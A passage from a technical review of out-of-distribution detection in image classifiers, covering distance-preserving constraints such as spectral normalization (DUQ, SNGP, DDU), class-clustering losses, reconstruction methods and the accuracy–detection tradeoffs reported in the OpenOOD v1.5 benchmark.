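A network avoids collapse if inputs that are far apart keep features that are far apart. Residual networks such as ResNet make this easier to arrange, because each block adds a correction to its input instead of replacing it:

f(x) = x + g(x).

Suppose g has a Lipschitz constant of at most a, meaning that it never stretches the distance between two inputs by more than a factor of a:

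‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ a‖x − x′‖, with a < 1.

The difference between the two outputs is (x − x′) + (g(x) − g(x′)). Its length is at most the sum of the two parts' lengths and at least their difference, so

(1 − a)‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ (1 + a)‖x − x′‖.

Each block therefore changes distances by a factor between 1 − a and 1 + a. Over L blocks the factors multiply, which gives bounds of (1 − a)^L and (1 + a)^L. For eight blocks:

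| a | Smallest factor | Largest factor | Largest ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.66 | 1.48 | 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.43 | 2.14 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | 25.6 | 6,561 |
| 0.9 | 0.00000001 | 170 | 17 billion |

With a = 0.5, the guarantee is weak. It rules out exact collapse, but a novel input could still end up at 0.4% of its original distance from a known one, while another pair of inputs moves 25 times further apart.

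Reducing a strengthens the guarantee but limits what the network can learn. As a approaches zero, each block passes on its input unchanged, so even with eight blocks, the last layer becomes a linear classifier of the first block's input. A linear classifier can't separate classes that need a curved boundary, such as two interlocking crescents.

Setting a to a moderate value limits the network in another way. Suppose two photographs of one species in different poses are ten times as far apart as photographs of two species in the same pose. With a = 0.1, eight blocks can reduce that ratio from 10 to 2 at best, so they can't gather each species into a tight cluster. The classifier may still be accurate, because the last layer can ignore the directions in which pose varies, but it has to learn those directions from less orderly features.

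### Why real image networks lack the guarantee

The usual way to limit a is spectral normalization. If g multiplies its input by a weight matrix W, adds a constant and applies a standard activation function such as ReLU, its Lipschitz constant is at most the spectral norm of W, the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. After each training step, the method estimates this norm. If it exceeds a chosen bound c, the method rescales the weights:

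W ← cW / (estimated norm of W).

The derivation applies if c is below 1. However, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020) used c = 6 for the image classifier in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, because tight bounds on convolutional layers hurt its predictions. With a = 6, the lower bound 1 − a is negative and guarantees nothing. They recommend the smallest c that keeps the original network's predictive performance. The accuracy losses in their results are therefore small partly because of how they chose the bound.

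Other layers weaken the guarantee further. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization layers in trained ResNets can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, so they extended spectral normalization to those layers. Image networks also compress their inputs. The Wide ResNet in these experiments reduces a CIFAR photograph's 3,072 pixel values to 640 features, so it can't preserve every difference between arbitrary images. It could still preserve the differences among real photographs, which fill only a small part of the space of possible images.

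Even a perfect guarantee would concern distances between pixel values. Shifting a photograph slightly can change most of its pixels without changing the species it shows, while a new species may differ from a known one in only a few pixels on the leg. Liu, Lin and colleagues argue that the two bounds together favour meaningful distances, since the upper bound stops the network from being too sensitive to trivial changes and the lower bound keeps it sensitive to important ones. But both bounds apply equally to trivial and important changes of the same size in pixel values.

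### DUQ, SNGP and DDU

Three methods combine a distance constraint with a detector that uses the resulting features. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (Gillis and Trappenberg, 2026) groups them as methods that estimate uncertainty from a single network, which avoids the extra computation of running several.

DUQ (deterministic uncertainty quantification) replaces the softmax layer with a learned centre, or centroid, for each class. A class's score falls as the squared distance between the transformed features and its centroid grows. The nearest centroid gives the label, and a large distance to it indicates a novel input. To prevent collapse, DUQ adds a gradient penalty to the loss. This penalty grows as the output's sensitivity to small input changes rises above or falls below a fixed value.

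This penalty can restrict a residual network too much. In one dimension, the slope of x + g(x) is 1 + g′(x). If the penalty requires a slope of 1, the simplest solution is g′(x) = 0, so the block learns only to pass on its input. Liu, Lin and colleagues raise this objection when they compare DUQ with their own method.

That method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), applies spectral normalization to the hidden layers and replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. The new layer computes logits z_k and a variance v(x), which grows as the features move away from those of the training data. In the version from Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, the class probabilities are

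softmax(z / √(1 + λv(x))),

where λ is a constant. A large variance flattens the probabilities but, like ODIN's temperature, can't change the label. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from the new layer's logits and from training with the constraint.

For novelty detection, the 2020 experiments used the uncertainty

K / (K + Σ_k exp(z_k)),

where K is the number of classes. This value falls as Σ_k exp(z_k) rises, so it ranks inputs exactly as the energy score does. SNGP's improvement in detection comes from different logits, not from a new way of reading them.

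Deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) keeps the softmax layer. It trains the network with spectral normalization, then fits a Gaussian to each class's features and uses the resulting density as the novelty score, which resembles the Mahalanobis score. Fitting the Gaussians doesn't change the predicted labels, so only the spectral normalization can change accuracy.

The table gives ID accuracy from two sets of experiments. Liu, Lin and colleagues used a Wide ResNet, and Postels and colleagues used a ResNet-50.

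| Method | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network | 96.0% | 79.8% | 88.2% | 61.0% |
| DUQ | 94.7% | 78.5% | 86.0% | did not converge |
| SNGP | 95.9% | 79.9% | 90.3% | 61.1% |
| DDU | not tested | not tested | 88.4% | 60.9% |

Of the three methods, only DUQ consistently lost accuracy, by 1.3 to 2.2 points. Liu, Padhy and colleagues attribute its difficulties to unstable training and to a penalty that restricts the network too much on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100. The second explanation only partly fits the Wide ResNet results, since DUQ also lost accuracy on the easier CIFAR-10, by 1.3 points. The comparison changes the output layer and the penalty together, so it can't show which one lowered accuracy. Postels and colleagues attribute DUQ's failure on CIFAR-100 to its centroids, which became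 very noisy with so few images per class.

SNGP and DDU were within 0.2 points of the ordinary network's accuracy, except that SNGP gained 2.1 points on ResNet-50. That gain probably wouldn't carry over to a well-trained classifier, because the ordinary ResNet-50 was nearly eight points less accurate than the Wide ResNet and had more room to improve. Two choices also favoured accuracy. Postels and colleagues set the strength of each constraint to minimize validation loss, and SNGP's Wide ResNet was trained for 250 passes over the data instead of the standard 200.

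Liu, Lin and colleagues also tested SNGP's two parts separately on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the novel inputs. They measured detection by AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Like AUROC, AUPR is higher for better detectors, but it also depends on the mix of known and novel inputs.

| Change to the network | ID accuracy | AUPR |
|---|---|---|
| none | 79.8% | 74.5% |
| spectral normalization only | 79.9% | 74.5% |
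| Gaussian-process layer only | 79.2% | 74.6% |
| both (SNGP) | 79.9% | 80.1% |

Neither the new output layer nor spectral normalization improved detection by itself. The output layer alone lowered accuracy by 0.6 points, but combining them did not. We would expect this if the output layer needs meaningful distances and spectral normalization helps preserve them. SNGP's more certain drawback was speed. On CIFAR-10, it took 6.25 milliseconds per image, compared with 3.91 for the ordinary network and 38.1 for an ensemble of ten networks.

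Constraints that limit the number of features can lower accuracy much more. Postels and colleagues also tested PostNet, which learns a probability density for each class in the latent space while it trains the classifier. It requires a latent space of at most about ten dimensions. PostNet matched the ordinary network's 88.2% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes. On CIFAR-100 it reached only 52.0%, nine points below the ordinary network, apparently because ten dimensions were too few for a hundred classes.

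The constraints also had little effect on a harder task, labelling every pixel of a street scene. Postels and colleagues measured the average overlap between predicted and true regions. On real photographs, it was 50.3% for the ordinary network, 51.9% for SNGP and 50.5% for DDU. On simulated driving scenes, it was 42.2%, 42.4% and 40.8%, which puts DDU 1.4 points below the ordinary network.

### Does a stronger constraint give a better detector?

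If distance preservation explains the benefit, strengthening the constraint should improve the uncertainty estimates, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits with constraints of different strengths, then rotated the test digits by up to 180 degrees. They measured how well each method's uncertainty estimates separated right from wrong predictions, and correlated this measure with the constraint's strength.

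The correlation between the strength of the distance constraint and the quality of the uncertainty estimates was −0.83 for DUQ, −0.30 for DDU and 0.58 for SNGP. Postels and colleagues conclude that the two are not strongly related, and they report the same for novelty detection. The relation was strong for DUQ, but a stronger penalty went with worse estimates. Postels and colleagues suspect the cause is that pixel distance matches meaning poorly.

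The result may not apply to large image classifiers. Postels and colleagues describe the digit network as having three hidden layers and no residual connections. Without those connections, spectral normalization limits how much distances can grow but doesn't stop them from shrinking to zero. The experiment could therefore fail to show a benefit that depends on residual connections.

A newer experiment tests the explanation more directly. Spectral normalization limits the weights, so it might help only as a regularizer. *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) compared spectral normalization with strong weight decay, which also restrains the weights but sets no limits on distances. The researchers took the inputs of 13 real data tables and generated the target values from known families of random functions, which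 let them compute the true uncertainty at each input.

They trained eight kinds of neural network in three versions: plain, with spectral normalization, and with strong weight decay. For each network, they measured distance preservation as the rank correlation between input distance and feature distance across pairs of nearby inputs. The table shows changes relative to the plain version.

| Measure | Spectral normalization | Strong weight decay |
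|---|---|---|
| Distance preservation, all eight methods | +0.21 | +0.01 |
| Prediction error, all eight methods | 0.57 times | 0.83 times |
| Correlation with true uncertainty, four methods that read one network's features | +0.10 to +0.11 | +0.02 to +0.05 |

Weight decay provided at most about half of the improvement in uncertainty estimates, so regularization alone doesn't explain it. Two of the four methods, both of which apply a Laplace approximation to the last layer's features, improved most where distance preservation had risen most. Once the analysis accounted for distance preservation and prediction error, spectral normalization had no remaining effect on how well these two tracked the spread of plausible functions. The other two also improved, but distance preservation didn't explain why. Ensembles, which measure disagreement between networks, preserved distances better without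 giving better uncertainty estimates.

Plain networks also preserved distances less well when they had more residual blocks, as the multiplying bounds would suggest, and spectral normalization improved preservation more in these deeper networks. The networks had at most four blocks, so the effect could be larger in a deep image classifier.

Spectral normalization also reduced prediction error by 43% on average. This is good evidence that a distance constraint need not lower accuracy, but the models predicted numbers from tables with a modest number of columns. Distances between such inputs are easier to interpret than distances between photographs, and a regularizer can help more when the tables are small.

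Preserving distances is not enough to detect novel inputs that are no farther from the training data than known ones. Wizgall and colleagues trained models on chemical measurements of white wine and used red wine as the novel input. Spectral normalization raised the AUROC of one Laplace method from 93.3% to 98.2%. When they compared only red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, it still raised the AUROC from 42.4% to 58.0%, but a classifier trained to tell the two colours apart reached 95.4%. The matched wines still differed in their measurements, but through unusual combinations of values rather than distance. This result comes from a single pair of datasets, with only 134 wines of each colour left after matching.

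### Drawing each class together

Other methods gather each known class into a small region of the latent space and leave the rest empty for novel inputs, rather than preserving the distances between all inputs.

Both approaches can make sense. In the two-dimensional example, suppose class B ranges from v = −6 to v = 6. A novel input at v = 5 then lies inside the class's normal range, even though the network keeps v. If training shrinks the class to a narrow band around v = 0 but leaves the novel input at v = 5, the input falls outside the band. But the network may shrink the class by ignoring v altogether, which moves the novel input into the band too.

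*Class Anchor Clustering* (2020), or CAC, sets a fixed target for each class in the space of logits. The anchor for class k has the value α in position k and zero elsewhere. If d_k is the distance from the logit vector z to that anchor and y is the true class, the loss is

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(d_y − d_j)) + λd_y.

The first term is cross-entropy with the negative distances in place of the logits, so it makes the correct anchor the nearest one. The second pulls the logits towards that anchor even after the label is right. The nearest anchor gives the label, but this rule is less of a change than it seems, because

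d_k² = ‖z‖² − 2αz_k + α².

Only the middle term depends on the class, so the nearest anchor always belongs to the class with the largest logit. Any change in accuracy must therefore come from training.

The two terms are also largely compatible. When z reaches the correct anchor, its distance to every other anchor is α√2. With ten classes and α = 10, the first term is then less than 0.00001, so reaching the anchor barely interferes with classification. The terms are more likely to conflict, as they can in any combined loss, on images that the network can't place cleanly. *Class Anchor Clustering* reports better novelty detection than other distance-based methods without a loss of classification accuracy.

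CIDER, from *How to Exploit Hyperspherical Embeddings for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2022), places features on a sphere by scaling each vector to length one. Each class has a prototype, a typical direction μ_k. For an image with scaled features u and true class y, one part of the loss draws the image towards its prototype:

−log [ exp(u·μ_y/T) / Σ_k exp(u·μ_k/T) ],

where T is a temperature. A second part pushes the prototypes away from one another. Tight classes with wide gaps between them make distance-based scores, such as the distance to the nearest stored features, more informative.

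The first part of the loss has the form of a softmax classifier, so it supports classification directly. The second part ignores similarities between classes, so it pushes two breeds of dog apart as strongly as a dog and a truck at the same distance. With ten classes, the most even arrangement puts every pair of prototypes about 96 degrees apart. Such an arrangement needs at least 999 dimensions for 1,000 classes, one fewer than the number of classes, so a small latent space can't provide it. These demands could lower accuracy when classes share many features or the latent space has too few dimensions, but the loss alone doesn't imply a drop in either case.

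If ordinary training continues long enough, it also produces neural collapse, in which the features of each known class converge on their class mean and the means spread out evenly. This differs from feature collapse, in which the network maps novel inputs to the same region of feature space as known ones, and either can occur without the other.

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) finds that stronger neural collapse in a layer improves novelty detection but makes its features less useful for new tasks. Stronger collapse does not necessarily lower ID accuracy, but it would matter to a mosquito control programme that later wanted to reuse the features to recognize more species, because collapsed features have lost much of the variation within and between the original classes.

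The method in that paper uses different geometries in different parts of the network. A regularizer keeps the features varied in the earlier layers, and a fixed projection near the output encourages neural collapse. The detector can use the collapsed features, and new tasks can use the varied ones. An operator who never plans to reuse the features for new tasks has less reason to keep them varied.

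### Keeping information by reconstructing the input

A network can also learn to keep information without any rule about distances. *Classification-Reconstruction Learning for Open-Set Recognition* (2018), or CROSR, adds a decoder that rebuilds the image from compact codes taken at several layers. Training minimizes the sum of the classification loss and the reconstruction error, so the codes must retain details that the labels alone would not require. CROSR uses these codes together with the logits to detect unknown classes.

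CROSR's stated aim is to detect unknown classes without harming accuracy on known ones. A later criticism is that joint training with reconstruction causes "classification degradation". This is plausible because the reconstruction error includes every pixel. In a trap photograph, most pixels may show the background, so the shared layers can reduce the error by encoding the texture of the tray instead of the markings on a leg. CROSR also feeds its outputs into OpenMax, which can change labels on its own, so a drop in accuracy may not come from reconstruction.

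MIR, a related method that Postels and colleagues also tested, didn't show a general loss of accuracy. It adds a decoder to an ordinary classifier and then fits a density to the features. Its accuracy was 88.9% on CIFAR-10 and 61.7% on CIFAR-100, compared with 88.2% and 61.0% for the ordinary network. In the street scenes, it gained 0.1 points on real photographs and lost 1.0 on simulated ones. In the digit experiment, MIR was the only method whose uncertainty estimates clearly improved with a stronger constraint, with a correlation of 0.76.

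*C2AE* (2019) avoids the conflict by training in two stages. The encoder first learns to classify. Its weights then stay fixed while a decoder learns to reconstruct the images, so reconstruction can't lower accuracy. However, this also means that reconstruction can't train the encoder to keep information it discarded while learning to classify.

### OLÉ, a geometric loss that fits the task

*OLÉ* (2017), short for orthogonal low-rank embedding, is a useful counterexample to the idea that constraining the latent space must cost accuracy. It encourages the features of each class to lie in a small set of directions, at right angles to those of every other class. For each training batch, let H_k be the matrix of features from class k and H the matrix of all features. Leaving aside a safeguard that keeps the features from shrinking to zero, the added loss is

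Σ_k ‖H_k‖_* − ‖H‖_*,

where ‖·‖_* is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values. This norm is small when the feature vectors share a few directions and large when they spread over many. The loss therefore concentrates each class while spreading the whole batch.

Suppose a batch contains one image from each of two classes, and both feature vectors have length one. Each class then has a nuclear norm of 1. If the two vectors are identical, the batch has a nuclear norm of 1.41, so the loss is 2 − 1.41 = 0.59. The loss falls to 0.07 when the vectors are 60 degrees apart and to zero when they are at a right angle. Moving the classes apart also makes them easier for the last layer to separate.

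In a face-recognition test, OLÉ reportedly helped the network reject unknown faces without a significant loss of accuracy on known ones. In object recognition, adding it to existing networks improved classification, particularly when training data were scarce. OLÉ needs enough dimensions to give each class its own directions. Because the loss includes only known classes, it does not prevent an unknown face from being mapped to a known person's direction.

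## How large is the accuracy cost under one protocol, and what does it buy?

Accuracy losses reported in separate papers are hard to compare because each paper uses its own networks, training schedules and novel images. OpenOOD v1.5, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests about 40 methods under the same rules and lists in-distribution (ID) accuracy next to the detection results.

### The protocol

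The benchmark has four sets of known classes: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, the 1,000 classes of ImageNet (ImageNet-1K) and a 200-class subset of them (ImageNet-200). For all but ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small residual network, for 100 epochs, three times per method, and report the average and standard deviation. For ImageNet-1K they used a pretrained ResNet-50 from torchvision, a public library of trained networks, and report a single result per method.

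For near-OOD detection, the CIFAR networks are tested on the other CIFAR dataset and Tiny ImageNet, and the ImageNet networks on SSB-hard and NINCO, a hand-picked set of 5,879 images. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from a set of scene images because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes, so a detector would have been right to accept them.

The benchmark uses separate groups of novel images for training outliers, tuning detectors and the final test, and the three groups share no classes. For the CIFAR networks, the training outliers come from 597 ImageNet classes and the tuning images from 20 held-out classes of Tiny ImageNet. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared classes with the test images, which turned novelty detection into ordinary supervised classification.

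### Why twenty detectors share one accuracy

For each set of known classes, all 20 post-hoc methods in OpenOOD's main results have the same accuracy, because OpenOOD takes only the novelty score from each method and reports the underlying classifier's accuracy. This holds even for ReAct, DICE, ASH and OpenMax, which can change labels in other set-ups.

These rows are also a fairer baseline for training-time changes than the plain softmax score. An operator who keeps the original labels can add any of the 20 detectors to the ordinary network without losing accuracy, so a method that lowers accuracy should detect more than the best of them.

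| Known classes | ID accuracy | Softmax, near-OOD AUROC | Softmax, far-OOD AUROC | Best post-hoc, near-OOD | Best post-hoc, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.06% | 88.03% | 90.73% | 90.64% (k-nearest neighbour) | 93.48% (ViM) |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.25% | 80.27% | 77.76% | 81.05% (maximum logit) | 82.92% (relative Mahalanobis) |
| ImageNet-200 | 86.37% | 83.34% | 90.13% | 83.69% (softmax with a tuned temperature) | 93.90% (ASH) |
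| ImageNet-1K | 76.18% | 76.02% | 85.23% | 78.17% (ASH) | 95.74% (ASH) |

The last two columns are somewhat optimistic because they report the best detector, chosen after the test, while an operator would have to choose one without knowing which will score best. ASH leads on ImageNet-1K but reaches only 75.27% on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-10, almost 13 points below plain softmax.

### How much accuracy the training-time changes lose

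Zhang and colleagues summarize the losses as slight, within one point for most training methods. Their results include 41 accuracy figures for training-time changes (leaving aside data augmentation), and 26 of these are less than a point below the ordinary network or no lower at all. The losses are not spread evenly, though:

| Known classes | Methods with an accuracy figure | Median loss, points | Methods losing over 1 point | Largest loss, points |
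|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 0.47 | 3 | 3.90 (CSI) |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 1.32 | 7 | 15.65 (CSI) |
| ImageNet-200 | 11 | 0.55 | 3 | 18.26 (UDG) |
| ImageNet-1K | 6 | 0.43 | 2 | 3.37 (MOS) |

On CIFAR-100, more than half of the methods lose more than a point of accuracy. ImageNet-200 has twice as many classes but a smaller median loss, so the number of classes can't be the whole reason. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, which may leave the network less able to learn a second objective.

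### What the losses buy

The next table gives selected results. Figures in brackets are changes, in points, from the ordinary network with the softmax score. RotPred trains the network to predict both an image's class and how far it has been rotated. UDG trains on extra unlabelled images, which it sorts by clustering.

| Known classes | Training | ID accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
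| CIFAR-100 | Generalized ODIN | 74.46% (−2.79) | 77.15% (−3.12) | 85.67% (+7.91) |
| CIFAR-100 | RotPred | 76.03% (−1.22) | 76.43% (−3.84) | 88.40% (+10.64) |
| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 76.84% (−0.41) | 88.30% (+8.03) | 81.41% (+3.65) |
| CIFAR-10 | RotPred | 95.35% (+0.29) | 92.68% (+4.65) | 96.62% (+5.89) |
| CIFAR-10 | LogitNorm | 94.30% (−0.76) | 92.33% (+4.30) | 96.74% (+6.01) |
| CIFAR-100 | ARPL | 70.70% (−6.55) | 74.94% (−5.33) | 73.69% (−4.07) |
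| CIFAR-100 | CSI | 61.60% (−15.65) | 71.45% (−8.82) | 66.31% (−11.45) |
| ImageNet-200 | UDG | 68.11% (−18.26) | 74.30% (−9.04) | 82.09% (−8.04) |

Generalized ODIN trades accuracy for better novelty detection on CIFAR-100. It mislabels about 250 more of the 9,000 known test images than the ordinary network does. Random variation between training runs doesn't explain the difference, because the standard deviation of accuracy across runs was only 0.04 points for Generalized ODIN and 0.10 for the ordinary network. The loss is also close to the 2.7 points that Hsu and colleagues found with a larger network.

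Generalized ODIN loses accuracy but raises far-OOD AUROC by almost eight points over softmax. Relative Mahalanobis distance, however, reaches 82.92% on the ordinary network with no loss of accuracy, and Generalized ODIN beats it by fewer than three points. Generalized ODIN's far-OOD result also varies by 1.58 points between runs, and its near-OOD detection is worse than softmax's. RotPred has a better tradeoff on CIFAR-100. It loses 1.22 points of accuracy and beats the best post-hoc detector by 5.5 points on far-OOD inputs, though it also does worse on near-OOD ones. Either method makes sense only for an operator who expects mostly far-OOD inputs.

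Some methods improve detection with little or no visible loss of accuracy. Outlier Exposure mislabels about 37 more CIFAR-100 images, which lowers accuracy by 0.41 points, about the same as its run-to-run spread of 0.42 points. Its near-OOD AUROC is 7.3 points above that of the best post-hoc detector, with a spread of about 0.1. On CIFAR-10, RotPred's apparent gain in accuracy is smaller than its run-to-run spread of 0.52 points, so it isn't evidence that RotPred improves the classifier. But RotPred shows no visible loss of accuracy, and it detects both kinds of novel input better than any post-hoc method.

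Three runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation and could easily miss a true accuracy loss of a few tenths of a point. LogitNorm's loss on CIFAR-10 is borderline, at between two and three times the standard deviation. On CIFAR-100 it loses 0.91 points with a standard deviation of 0.17, which is harder to attribute to chance. Wei and colleagues measured losses of only 0.06 and 0.11 points on a Wide ResNet, so LogitNorm's effect on accuracy seems to depend on the network or the training settings.

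CSI on CIFAR-100 and UDG on ImageNet-200 reduce both classification accuracy and novelty detection performance, by margins many times the spread in their results. ARPL does the same on CIFAR-100, although it is designed to protect accuracy.

RotPred and CSI both make the network represent rotation, but on CIFAR-100 RotPred loses only 1.22 points of accuracy, while CSI loses 15.65. Rotation alone is therefore unlikely to explain CSI's loss. The cause could be the rest of CSI's contrastive training, or settings that don't suit this network.

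The same method can fall into different groups on different data. On CIFAR-10, UDG loses 2.7 points of accuracy but improves on softmax's detection of novel inputs by 1.9 points for near-OOD inputs and 3.3 for far-OOD ones. Generalized ODIN improves far-OOD detection by 7.9 points on CIFAR-100 but by only 0.3 on ImageNet-1K, where it still loses 1.3 points of accuracy.

### Small datasets and ImageNet

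Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods do best on small datasets and post-hoc methods on large ones. The ImageNet-1K results clearly support the claim about large datasets. ASH, a post-hoc method, reaches 78.17% on near-OOD inputs and 95.74% on far-OOD ones, while the best training methods in the main comparison reach 76.52% (RotPred) and 92.18% (CIDER).

The rule holds less well on ImageNet-200. Outlier Exposure has the highest near-OOD AUROC, at 84.84%, but loses 0.55 points of accuracy. NPOS, which generates artificial outliers in feature space, has the highest far-OOD AUROC, at 94.49%. Both beat the best post-hoc detector by about a point or less, and most other training methods do worse than that detector. Zhang and colleagues suggest that elaborate training may need larger networks or more time on large datasets, but they didn't test this.

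### AugMix raises both figures

Data augmentation trains a network on altered copies of its images. AugMix blends several randomly altered versions of each photograph. Its purpose is to make classifiers robust to changes in appearance, and it has no novelty term. On ImageNet-1K it nevertheless improved classification and detection together:

| Training | ID accuracy | Softmax, near-OOD AUROC | ReAct, near-OOD | ASH, near-OOD | ASH, far-OOD |
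|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 76.18% | 76.02% | 77.38% | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| AugMix | 77.63% | 77.49% | 79.94% | 82.16% | 96.05% |

The near-OOD gain is 1.5 points with softmax and 4.0 with ASH. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied training images make the network rely less on spurious features, such as fine-grained patterns that happen to occur with a class. A novel image can also contain these patterns and cause a confident prediction. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't test it.

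In the ImageNet-1K comparison, the training of the AugMix and torchvision networks may also differ in ways other than augmentation. The project's code page, OpenOOD (2022), lists the AugMix network as an official checkpoint, meaning that the method's developers trained it. On ImageNet-200, where Zhang and colleagues trained the networks themselves, AugMix still helped, but by much less. Accuracy rose from 86.37% to 87.01%, and near-OOD AUROC with ASH rose from 82.38% to 82.87%.

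Augmentation doesn't always have this effect. RegMixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave the best accuracy on ImageNet-200 (87.25%). It raised near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points with softmax but lowered it by 3.0 points with ASH. *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out of distribution Detection* (2025) lists AugMix, RandAugment and StyleAugment as effective for both accuracy and detection. In OpenOOD, however, StyleAugment lowered ImageNet-1K accuracy to 74.68%.

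AugMix with ASH had the highest near-OOD score on ImageNet-1K when Zhang and colleagues published, but newer methods have since scored higher. HyperAI's list of published results, *Out Of Distribution Detection On Near Ood*, reports an AUROC of 84.01% for ISH, Xu and colleagues' training method.

The official leaderboard, OpenOOD's *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), has six rankings, four for the standard tests and two that add known images with a changed appearance. According to GitPedia's *OpenOOD* (2026), the latest release is still v1.5, from June 2023, but the code now supports SCALE, both versions of AdaSCALE, and ISH.

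### How fair is the comparison?

Zhang and colleagues search for the best settings for post-hoc detectors on the tuning images. For training methods with special requirements, they use the developers' settings where possible, but these may suit a different network or schedule. A large accuracy loss such as CSI's may therefore overstate what the method would lose after careful tuning. The code leaves the automatic search off by default, so results that other researchers produce with it may come from untuned detectors.

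On ImageNet-1K, the bias can instead favor the new method. Where no official checkpoint existed, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the torchvision network for 30 more epochs with the new method but gave the ordinary network no extra training. RotPred and LogitNorm appear to gain 0.37 and 0.27 points of accuracy, but both are less accurate than the network that Xu and colleagues gave ten more epochs of ordinary training. The apparent gains could therefore be small losses, and ImageNet-1K has no run-to-run spread to judge them against.

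The benchmark has no accuracy figures for CIDER and NPOS, which train the features without a final linear layer, because their official code had no exact procedure for measuring accuracy. It therefore can't show whether CIDER's geometry lowers accuracy. Zhang and colleagues lacked the computing power to run CSI, NPOS and VOS (another method that uses artificial outliers) on ImageNet. They also left out training with outliers on ImageNet-1K because suitable images that don't overlap with the test sets are hard to find. The comparison in which post-hoc methods lead on ImageNet therefore omits several training methods.

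Outlier Exposure improves detection with almost no loss of accuracy, but this result needs the most caution. Its training outliers come from ImageNet, as do the photographs in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets for CIFAR-100, although the classes differ. Zhang and colleagues conclude that outlier data helps mainly when the test images resemble it. Outlier Exposure's far-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-100 is 81.41%, below the 82.92% of relative Mahalanobis distance on the ordinary network. Its near-OOD average of 88.30% could come from near-perfect detection of Tiny ImageNet and about 77% on CIFAR-10, the other near-OOD test set. *RankOOD* (2026), which compares a newer method with OpenOOD's results, treats the Outlier Exposure figures as less reliable for the same reason.

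Lee and Kang (2026) show in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty* that a detector can learn to recognize a dataset instead of novelty. They used some novel images to fit scoring rules to the features of trained classifiers, then tested the rules on other images from the same novel dataset and on images from a novel dataset left out of the fitting. A linear rule fitted to the features of CIFAR-100 networks had an AUROC of 94.5% when the test dataset was used in fitting and 74.7% when it was left out. A score with no fitting reached 80.8%. On ImageNet, the linear rule's AUROC fell from 98.9% to 91.7% when the dataset was left out.

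The same experiment supports OpenOOD's way of tuning simple detectors. OpenOOD takes its tuning images from Tiny ImageNet or OpenImage-O, which also serve as test sets, so tuning might have inflated the results. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they chose a single constant on these images. Outlier Exposure uses outliers to adjust a whole network, which can learn far more about what a dataset looks like. Lee and Kang didn't test Outlier Exposure, but their result is a reason to expect it to gain less on novel inputs from another source.

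### Four training objectives under the same protocol

Zhang and colleagues mostly compare methods designed for novelty detection. In *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification*, Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş (2026) compared four general-purpose objectives using ResNet-18 and OpenOOD's data. They tuned each objective for accuracy on held-out known images and trained a model with it five times, which avoids some of the problems with borrowed settings.

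Besides cross-entropy, they tested three alternatives. Prototype loss pulls each image towards a learned centre for its class. Average Precision loss trains each class's score to rank images of that class above all others. Triplet loss takes an image a, another image p of the same class and an image n of a different class, and computes

max(0, D(a, p) − D(a, n) + 1),

where D is the squared distance between features. It falls to zero once the image from the other class is farther away than the one from the same class by a margin of 1. Each cell below gives ID accuracy, near-OOD AUROC and far-OOD AUROC, in percent.

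| Objective | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 94.95 / 88.23 / 90.98 | 77.10 / 80.94 / 80.46 | 86.66 / 83.54 / 91.16 |
| Prototype | 95.06 / 87.87 / 91.28 | 78.18 / 79.95 / 79.85 | 86.07 / 80.78 / 89.73 |
| Average Precision | 94.93 / 88.80 / 92.34 | 77.21 / 79.32 / 77.68 | 86.71 / 82.47 / 90.54 |
| Triplet | 93.56 / 88.85 / 92.25 | 69.00 / 76.95 / 80.50 | 68.12 / 74.44 / 84.70 |

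With ten classes, triplet loss appears to give up only a little accuracy for better detection, but Average Precision loss detects almost as well without losing accuracy. With 100 classes, triplet loss lowers accuracy by 8.1 points, and its far-OOD lead of 0.04 points is much smaller than the spread of about one point. With 200 classes, it does worse on every measure. Genç and colleagues suggest that useful triplets are harder to find among many classes. The formula makes this plausible, since the network learns nothing from a triplet that already satisfies the margin, but they didn't test this explanation.

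Prototype loss raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.1 points, about twice its spread, but lowered near-OOD AUROC by a point. Genç and colleagues found cross-entropy the most consistent of the four losses overall.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective on detection, because triplet networks were scored by distance to the nearest training image and the others by softmax probabilities. It probably understates how well networks trained with cross-entropy can detect novel inputs. In Zhang and colleagues' results, a k-nearest-neighbour score on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network reached 90.64% on near-OOD inputs and 92.96% on far-OOD ones, higher than all four objectives in the table.

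### A test on apple leaves

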